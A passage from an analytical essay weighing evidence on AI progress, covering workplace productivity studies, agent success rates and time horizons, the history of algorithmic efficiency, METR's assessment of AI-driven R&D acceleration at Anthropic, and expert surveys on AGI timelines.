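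The first trial may have had a milder form of the same bias. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant writes that he withheld large, open-ended tasks and tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

### Graded samples of professional work

Another approach is to give models copies of real assignments and have people grade the results. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, collected tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work. Graders from the same occupation compared a model's document, spreadsheet or presentation with an expert's, without knowing which was which. They rated the best model's work as good as the expert's or better in just under half of the comparisons. In December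 2025, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) got a very different result that same autumn in *Remote Labor Index*. They gave agents 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural drawings, animations and video games. The best agent completed only 2.5% of them to a standard that a reasonable client would accept.

Part of the gap comes from the type of work. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, while many freelance projects require specialised software and careful checking of the result. GDPval tasks also come with the files the model needs, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that giving models more context improved their scores.

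The scoring rules also differ. Suppose a project has 20 requirements, and both the model and an expert independently meet each one 90% of the time. A grader who compares their work should prefer the model's about half the time. But the chance that the model meets all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. The same model can therefore score 50% when compared with an imperfect expert and 12% when judged by a client who accepts no faults. Neither 2025 result describes the models of late 2026, but the gap between them is a good reason to check how a success rate was scored before applying it to a job.

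### Code written and software released

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) used company records to follow 802 developers at a company with a "2x" mandate for their output. AI came to write about 90% of their pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting). Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold.

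The company kept up partly by letting more changes through without human review. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Because the total number of changes had tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The share that received an automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

AI-written changes were larger than others, but the company accepted them as often. They took 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance, even after the researchers adjusted for size, author and month. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a similar result from 278,790 review conversations, in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code.

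Developers can make three times as many changes without producing three times as much useful software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared coding activity with finished products. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If both figures applied to the same developers, each release would involve about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before.

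Some of the extra activity could have gone into making software better, which wouldn't show up in a count of releases. But if the benefit to users had grown nearly as much as coding activity, downloads would probably have risen more. This is fairly strong evidence against measuring productivity by lines of code or accepted changes.

### Research tasks inside AI companies

OpenAI has published the most detailed record of what agents achieve on work that people want done. An AI classifier reads researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimates how long the work would have taken a person, and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome is uncertain. Nobody times a person on the same task, so errors in the estimated durations would shift the results.

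Success depends heavily on the type of task. OpenAI reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from iXBT, also gives rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train.

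OpenAI warns that changes in the tasks researchers delegate may have affected the trend. If a tenth of all tasks were monitoring, with a rate of 79%, and the rest were code for running models, with a rate of 25%, the overall rate would be 30%. Raising the share of monitoring to four tenths would lift it to 47% even if the agents did not improve. The trend could also understate improvement, because researchers have been giving agents more high-level work as the agents improve.

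OpenAI's success rates for two lengths of task are enough to estimate a time horizon by METR's method, which fits a straight line to the log-odds of success. The calculation below places each group of tasks at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
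| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

A trend drawn from two points is only rough, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than any task in the calculation. Still, the length of task that agents complete half the time grew almost as fast as on METR's benchmark, while the length they complete 80% of the time hardly grew.

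### Naam's case against the forecasting charts

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) argues that benchmark horizons and the forecasts built on them badly overstate what AI can do at work. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal tasks, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes for Google's. The Google data, which the company published when it announced Gemini 4 Argon, cover a single period.

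For comparison, Naam estimated what METR's benchmark would show for current models. Among the models METR had tested, five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. The resulting estimates, roughly six to nine hours, are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress from the AI Futures Project, gives figures more than 100 times the internal ones. Naam acknowledges that the AI Futures Project expected a gap and has since revised its forecast.

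A constant gap would only push back the forecast dates. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

The best reply is that METR's and OpenAI's estimates may assume different kinds of worker. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, a task labelled as one hour there could count as ten on METR's scale, which would cut the 33-fold gap to about threefold. However, an AI classifier made OpenAI's estimates, and it isn't clear which kind of worker they describe.

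The size of the gap also depends on the required success rate. In the table, OpenAI's agents have a horizon of 2.2 hours at a 50% success rate. Naam reproduces an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If Todd means a 50% success rate, the gap is about 16-fold, and the same tenfold adjustment would remove most of it. At 80%, a larger gap remains after the adjustment, which also can't explain why the 80% horizon grew so slowly.

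The two kinds of data also differ in how they count help. The November rates cover tasks that agents completed on their own. In the earlier data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. If a researcher corrects an agent once and it finishes a six-hour job, the researcher has saved most of a day, but the agent has not worked autonomously. The internal rates therefore understate how useful the agents are, though not how much supervision they need.

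Naam is right that a benchmark horizon doesn't show how long a job an employer can hand over to AI. His data are weaker evidence that AI's abilities have grown slowly, because the result depends heavily on whether he uses an 80% or 50% success rate. The charts are most clearly misleading about reliability, which matters more at work than on most benchmarks.

### Open-ended tasks

Models did badly on the judgment tasks that Kinniment and colleagues included in METR's November study. This is likely because developers can't easily use reinforcement learning where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

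An earlier METR study compared people and agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, an open-ended contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. Using interviews with two leading contributors and figures from an AI model, METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. Most of that time went into ideas that failed.

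METR gave each of six models up to $10,000 to improve on a record from March 2026. Two older models made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains how METR turned these results into an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an agent achieve the same improvement. The best agent's horizon was about $3,300, and people were better value only above that budget.

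METR calls the cost of the human work very uncertain, and the agents started from a record that many people had already optimised. But the result fits the other evidence on open-ended work, in which agents find cheap improvements quickly, then get less from additional spending than people do. The competition's maintainer considered about 70% of the agents' ideas usable, but many were not very original.

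### Limits of the models and limits of organisations

Workplaces add difficulties that even open-ended tests leave out. Lee points out that one task often depends on another, that goals change during a project, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good. An agent may also lack knowledge that its colleagues have never written down. An employer can supply it, but a good worker would notice the gap and ask, so these failures are partly the model's.

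Checking makes unreliability expensive. Suppose a person needs h hours for a task and r hours to check an agent's attempt, and must start again if the attempt has failed. With a success rate of p, the expected time is

r + (1 − p) × h

Delegating saves time only if the checking time, r, is less than p × h, the success rate multiplied by the time the person would take to do the task. For a three-hour task, checking must take less than about 41 minutes at OpenAI's March success rate of 23%, or 83 minutes at October's 46%. The formula holds only if the person catches every error. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct, so a quick check is often not enough.

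Better models would shorten this work, but a company can also shorten it with better tests and clearer instructions. At the company with the "2x" mandate, reviewers spent longer on AI-written changes, and the company had not added reviewers as fast as it added code.

OpenAI's researchers use agents every day and build the tools around them, so slow adoption can't explain why agents fail at half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. Those failures mostly reflect the limits of the models and of the instructions they receive. People at most other companies have barely begun to use the available AI tools. The National cites surveys in which 88% of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business in 2025, but agent use was below 10% in almost every function. People used generative AI for only 5.7% of working hours that August. Even if it had doubled what they produced in those hours, total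 output would have risen by 5.7%.

The developers in METR's 2025 trial were working on individual tasks in projects they knew well, with no company to reorganise, so their slowdown doesn't support The National's reading of it as a sign that the bottleneck is organisational. Lack of trust is a better example of an organisational bottleneck. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new benchmark record won't by itself persuade companies to give agents control. This caution is reasonable while agents fail unpredictably on short tasks, but it could continue after they become reliable if managers judge new models by their experience with old ones.

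Companies can keep gaining from AI for years after models stop improving, as factories did from electricity once their owners rebuilt them around electric motors. Companies can also gain very little while models improve quickly. Economy-wide productivity figures are therefore a poor guide to whether scaling still works. Comparing successive models on a fixed set of realistic tasks, such as GDPval, provides better evidence.

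## Whether the hardest research is done: past breakthroughs and AI's part in new ones

Altman claims that the least likely part of the work is behind us, and the work that matters most for this claim is research on AI itself. Researchers can estimate how much each past discovery contributed, check whether progress now takes more effort than it used to, and measure how much of that effort AI supplies.

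### What better methods have contributed

If an older method needs 10²² FLOP to reach a certain loss and a newer one needs 10²¹, algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold. Few developers retrain old designs at modern sizes, so researchers usually have to estimate the gain statistically. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated it from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, using the models' losses on Wikipedia articles and on Penn Treebank, an older text collection.

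They started from the Chinchilla formula and replaced parameters and tokens with "effective" amounts that grow with the calendar year:

N_eff = N × e^(at) and D_eff = D × e^(bt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b measure how fast researchers learn to get more from each parameter and each token. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b. If effective parameters double every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute doubles every 8 months.

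Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold, though they warn that they never observed a gain even half that large between any two models in their data. Physical compute grew about a millionfold in the same period, so added compute contributed more than better methods did.

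Efficiency figures also measure progress only after some system has achieved a result for the first time. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier fell 44-fold in seven years. They add that this number leaves out all the work that made such a classifier possible. With the methods of a few decades earlier, the required compute might have been astronomical. This omission matters for Altman's claim because the least likely steps may have been those that first made something possible, and the efficiency trend would not include them.

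### A few large changes or many small ones

Ho's team assumed a constant rate of improvement, so their trend can't show whether progress came steadily or in jumps. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the individual discoveries behind that progress. They took a small modern transformer and undid its improvements, such as a newer way of encoding word order or a better optimizer, one at a time. Most had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

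The gains also overlapped. If all the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, had simply multiplied, an LSTM would have needed 21.7 times as much compute as the modern transformer. It needed only 7.9 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues were trying to explain a 22,000-fold gain. Even after adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better tokenizers and better data, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at this small scale.

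They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the gap widened with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, and they estimated a factor of about 77 at the compute budgets of 2017. By contrast, a transformer without the main improvements made since 2017 was less efficient than a modern one by about the same factor at every size.

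Gundlach and colleagues' finding contradicts Sharma and Kaplan, who read earlier experiments as showing that transformers and the design they replaced differed by a constant factor. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the switch to transformers made the scaling curve steeper.

### How one invention can look like years of progress

A single change can produce an efficiency gain that keeps growing, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an old design's removable loss falls as C^(−0.08) and a new design's as C^(−0.10), and that the two are equally good at a small amount of compute, which the table counts as 1.

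| Compute | Removable loss, old design | Removable loss, new design | Compute the old design needs to match the new | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.45 | 1.58 | 0.003 | 0.3 times |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | None |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 316 | 3 times |
| 10,000 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 100,000 | 10 times |
| 100 million | 0.23 | 0.16 | 10 billion | 100 times |

The gain grows as C^(0.10/0.08 − 1), or C^0.25. If developers multiply their compute by 4.1 each year, which Gundlach and colleagues take as the historical rate, the measured gain over the old design rises by 42% a year. Someone who compared each year's best model with the old design would therefore measure steady algorithmic progress even if no one had found a new idea in years.

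Gundlach and colleagues found the same effect in their own estimates. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers gains about 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but gains nothing after an initial factor of two when compared with ordinary transformers. An annual rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little unless it comes with the name of the older method used for comparison.

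They attribute a 352-fold gain to the move from LSTMs to transformers at 2023 compute levels, which they estimate at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The correction from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's split between parameters and data contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted contributes a factor of 2.6. These multiply to a total gain of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total and the Chinchilla correction 16%.

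Ho and colleagues credited the transformer with only about a sevenfold gain, or a fifth of all algorithmic progress. Most of the disagreement comes from their formula, which gives transformers nearly the same advantage at every scale.

### What this history implies for Altman's claim

By Gundlach's figures, a couple of insights account for most of the measured algorithmic progress. This supports Altman's optimism about known methods, because these insights become more valuable as developers add compute. It also makes that optimism depend more on the supply of chips and money, because much of what looks like algorithmic progress would stop if compute stopped growing.

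But the estimate relies on a long extrapolation. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters, and a small error in the scaling exponent becomes a large error in the gain at 2023 scale. LSTMs might also do better with the years of tuning that transformers have had. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, which Patel and Han found contributed more than training recipes did between 2019 and 2025.

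One measurement fits poorly with the view that progress came from a few large insights. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs contributed nothing to this gain. It was also small by today's standards, so the gain didn't require very large scale. Better data and many ordinary refinements may therefore have contributed much more to progress than Gundlach's experiments suggest.

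None of these figures measures how unlikely a discovery was. The Chinchilla correction was valuable, but any well-funded team that tuned its small models properly could have made it. The transformer is a better candidate for an unlikely discovery, though nobody knows how long the field would have taken to find it, or something equally good, without its inventors.

The next large insight may be hard to recognise. In the first row of the table, the new design is worse than the old one, and a researcher who could run only small experiments would reject it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limited compute could prevent researchers from discovering better methods as well as from using them. This makes the remaining research harder, because it requires both compute and cleverness.

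### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Even if past AI research was hard, the remaining work should be harder on average, because researchers usually start with the ideas that are most promising and easiest to try. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Bloom and colleagues (2020) that keeping up a steady rate of progress took ever more research effort in industries as different as agriculture and semiconductors.

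Economists often describe this with a simple formula for the growth rate of efficiency:

growth rate = constant × R^λ / A^β

R is research effort, which includes people, experiments and AI assistance, and A is the level of efficiency already reached. A positive β means each advance makes the next one harder. If λ and β are both 1, doubling efficiency halves its growth rate unless research effort doubles as well.

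AI research appears to follow this pattern. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates that, each year, algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled, while staff at leading companies has grown two- to threefold and the stock of chips about 3.3-fold. Steady progress has therefore required steeply rising inputs. A company with 5,000 employees that tripled its staff every year would have over a million after five years, so human effort can't keep growing that fast for long.

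This is evidence that AI research is getting harder, but not that it is getting less likely to succeed. A company can still do harder research as long as it can buy more effort. So Altman's claim about likelihood could be true even if the most laborious research lies ahead.

AI lets companies add research labour without hiring anyone. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months before July 2026. But research also needs compute for experiments. In 2024, an estimated 90% or so of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other work, and the rest went to the final training runs of its models.

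Suppose a project spends half its time on thinking and programming and half on waiting for experiments. If AI makes the first half ten times as fast, the project takes 55% of its former time, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even infinitely fast agents would only double its speed. A central disagreement is how far better judgment can reduce the number of experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily labour can replace experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive.

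### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on AI's contribution comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR had access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount and records of AI use.

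METR estimated that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

That interval reflects only one way of analysing the data. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices. Overall, METR judged that the rate of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate wouldn't be surprising.

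METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI would have been about 1.2. At the low and high ends of METR's overall range, the same share would put AI's contribution at 0.24 and 1.6. The 80% is also very uncertain, so the study is much stronger evidence that AI contributed noticeably than it is for any particular size of contribution.

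The guess rests partly on a process of elimination. METR's staff expected diminishing returns, so a marked acceleration needed some input to grow faster, and they were confident that it wasn't training compute. Interviews and surveys suggested that this input was AI, which Anthropic's researchers described using mainly as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR's view as that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

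The surveys add little evidence. The Indian Express reports that employees using the best internal model estimated in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to a whole company. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

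METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress within 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because new information had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times.

### What readers can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others a "roadmap" for going faster. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal, and that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations.

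Several facts suggest that METR reached its conclusions independently. It took no payment, though it used free tokens from Anthropic, and according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Some of its conclusions were also awkward for Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

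Even an honest outsider with full access can mistake a one-time improvement for a lasting change in speed.

### Reasoning training, or a single jump

nostalgebraist's rival explanation is that Anthropic was late in getting the gains from reasoning training that OpenAI got in 2024. METR's process of elimination can't easily exclude this. A new training method can speed up progress without any faster growth in compute and without AI doing the research.

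METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It also says that an unusually slow start between 2023 and 2025 might have made its estimate too high. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. This may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make its recent progress look too fast, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the first explanation is right, the extra pace would shrink from 0.9 to about 0.4.

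The timing somewhat weakens nostalgebraist's explanation. Anthropic's reasoning model Sonnet 3.7 was in use in the first half of 2025, before the acceleration that METR measured. The explanation therefore holds only if Anthropic didn't begin using reasoning training at full strength until several months later. That is possible, but nobody outside the company can confirm it.

Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at the released models on METR's chart could see a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. He was sceptical of that reading and thinks the unreleased models rule it out. The acceleration in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7 without the unreleased models, and adding them raised it to 1.9.

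The difference matters a great deal for forecasts. Suppose a company used to gain 10 points a year and then gained 19. Its yearly gain might now be 19 points, or it might have made a single jump of 9 points while its usual rate continued. Both explanations fit the past year's total, but the first predicts a gain of 19 points the following year and the second predicts 10.

Results from later models can help distinguish a single jump in progress from a lasting change in slope, which is why the unreleased models matter so much. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. Three models finished so close together are weak evidence of a slope, and outsiders can't test them. They make a single jump less likely but don't establish what caused the acceleration.

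The evidence suggests that progress really accelerated and that AI contributed, though the acceleration was probably smaller than the headline result if part of it was catching up. But the evidence comes from one company, and AECI consists largely of tasks whose answers are easy to verify. The progress may not extend to choosing a research direction, where models were weak in METR's other tests.

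### When would the process feed itself?

A doubled pace doesn't by itself mean that AI progress has become self-sustaining, because ideas get harder to find even as AI speeds up the search for them. Cunningham and colleagues calculate which effect is stronger while people, chips and other outside inputs stay fixed. Progress accelerates by itself if

return to research × p × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The second factor, p, is the proportional rise in research productivity for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. An efficiency gain adds 6.5 times its natural logarithm in index points, so doubling efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5, points.

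Since efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, Cunningham and colleagues set the return to 1. The condition then requires p to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. They estimate from the speed-ups AI engineers report that p has been about 9% since coding agents appeared.

Each doubling of efficiency is worth 4.5 points, so it would multiply research effort by about 1.5 at 9% per point and by about 2 at 15%. With a return of 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep the same pace. At 9%, AI makes up for only part of the rising difficulty, so each doubling takes longer than the last unless the company also adds people or chips.

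Cunningham and colleagues call this a very rough calculation. They think the 9% has been increasing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate, because published figures for algorithmic progress range from about 3-fold to 10-fold a year.

| Growth in efficiency per year | Growth in research effort per year | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
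|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3 times | 9 times | 0.5 | 31% |

The current 9% is already above the threshold if efficiency grows tenfold a year, but far below it if research effort has been growing much faster than people assumed, perhaps because of new coding agents. Public data are consistent with both possibilities.

Naam's doubts about large teams of agents also matter for estimating the return to research. If he is right, a thousand extra agents add much less than a thousand times the effort of one. Past growth in effort came mostly from people and chips, so a return calculated from it could be too high for a company that expands mainly by copying one model. No direct test on leading models supports either his view or the more optimistic assumption of Alan Chan and colleagues.

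### Temporary spurts and money

The process can also stall after a strong start. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with parts of the work that are easy to check, such as making models run efficiently on chips. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its efficiency. Once AI has exhausted such gains, progress depends on the parts of the work where AI helps less.

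AI progress could also be accelerating in only some areas. AI might rapidly get better at optimising training code while improving at its old pace in medicine or law. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress in the skills used for AI research can be self-reinforcing even if AI's usefulness elsewhere doesn't grow any faster. METR's result covers only well-specified tasks, so it fits narrow and broad acceleration equally well.

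But better models also earn more revenue, which pays for more chips, so progress can continue even if the software process is too weak to sustain itself. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues leave this revenue effect out of their calculation because it works more slowly.

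### What scale-dependent methods do to the forecast

Gundlach's findings are a problem for all these calculations, because past efficiency gains came partly from adding compute to methods that benefit from scale. If software alone is to drive the acceleration, compute stays nearly fixed and that part of the gains disappears. The historical return to research would then overstate the return to expect.

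Davidson (2026) accepts the argument in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* but thinks the error is small. The error depends on how much compute grows between discovering a method and measuring its benefit. In the invented table above, the gain from a new design grows as C^0.25, so a thousandfold increase in compute would inflate it 5.6-fold, but a threefold increase only 1.3-fold. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare their methods every few months or every year, so the inflation should be close to the smaller figure.

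He illustrates the correction with made-up numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, an apparent gain of 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company applies its 2026 methods with the 10²⁵ FLOP it used in 2025. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that result, the gain is 2.5-fold.

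Measured as a growth rate, this correction lowers the return to research by about a quarter. Davidson is right that this is small compared with the other uncertainties, but it can still change the answer when the estimate is near the threshold. With tenfold growth in efficiency, it would raise the required productivity gain from about 7% to nearly 10%, just above the current estimate of 9%.

The correction also assumes that researchers keep finding new methods at the same rate as before. With compute fixed, they would have no larger runs to show them which designs work better at larger scales despite doing worse at today's. AI systems doing research would face the same limit, however many a company could run. Companies could narrow the uncertainty by training models with their newest methods at earlier compute budgets and publishing the results, and Davidson asks them to release the data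 needed for this comparison.

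## Expert opinion and forecasts

No experiment has shown how far known methods can go, so much of the public debate relies on what experts expect. Their opinions are weaker evidence than measurements, but researchers know about unpublished work, including failed and unfinished experiments.

### Surveys about scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) ran the most widely cited survey. According to TechSpot, 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. The Decoder reports that two thirds of the participants came from academia. The survey accompanied a report that 24 experienced researchers prepared between summer 2024 and spring 2025, so the answers predate the contest results of 2025 and the solutions to open problems that models helped find in 2026.

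The question was whether scaling "current AI approaches" in general would lead all the way to AGI, although people often cite the result as a verdict on language models. Someone who expected ten more years of large gains before needing a new idea would have answered "unlikely", and so would someone who expected a stall within months. The 76% is therefore evidence against the view that nothing new is needed, but only weak evidence about how much progress known methods will make first.

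Fewer than 475 people may have answered this question, because AAAI (2025) let respondents choose their topics. Only 31% chose embodied AI, for example. If the same proportion chose AGI, the 76% would be a share of about 147 people, and the margin of error would still be only about seven points. Self-selection is a bigger concern, since people with strong views about AGI were probably more likely to choose the topic.

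A newer, smaller survey found a more even split. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online in early October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods are enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. The margin of error is about ten points, and the sample and wording differ from AAAI's, so the lower figure doesn't show that researchers changed their minds.

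Of the same researchers, 66% thought that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. This includes 22.3% who said it already exists, 24.3% who expected it within two years, and 19.4% who expected it in three to five. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18% of the sample believed both that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and that it is already here or will arrive within five years.

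### How definitions move the dates

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest survey, which ran in December 2024 and whose results were published in September 2026. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023 and analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

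AI Impacts asks respondents about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" is AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" comes when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second milestone should come no later than the first. Yet respondents gave the first a 50% chance of arriving by 2042 and the second a 50% chance by 2098.

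*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the dates in the 2023 round were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. The gap has since shrunk to 56 years, but Portfolio notes that the researchers who ran the survey still can't explain its size. Respondents may picture an exam question when they read "task" and a surgeon with patients, colleagues and a licence when they read "occupation". A date that moves by half a century when the wording changes is no use for planning. Changes over time in the answers to the same question are more useful.

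The Forecasting Research Institute used a stricter definition in the regular panel survey reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It asked for the chance that, before 2100, most panel members will agree that AGI exists. To qualify, a commercial system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the post instead describes the milestone as outperforming the best people at the vast majority of such tasks.

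The median expert put the chance at 80%. If it happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and it reaches 50% around 2057. These two estimates are approximate because medians from a group don't combine exactly.

| Survey | What has to happen | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines beat people at every task | 2042 |
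| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Most panel members agree that AI outperforms strong professionals in all desk jobs | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | A system matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | Three to five years away (middle answer) |

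Some forecasts with late dates also reflect doubts about how fast society can change more than doubts about AI. One expert quoted by Gizmodo wrote of a scenario of very rapid progress that "radical change in major systems just takes longer than 4-5 years". Someone could expect slow adoption for this reason and still expect scaling to work.

### The case that something is missing

People who think AGI will require new ideas argue that humans have an ability that language models lack, that more scaling and refinement won't supply it, and that AGI requires it. They disagree about what that ability is.

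Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs" to reach AGI. The gaps he named were learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning (Fortune, 2026). He defines AGI as having *all* human cognitive abilities, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists, so he could think AGI may need more breakthroughs and still expect known methods to take over a great deal of work.

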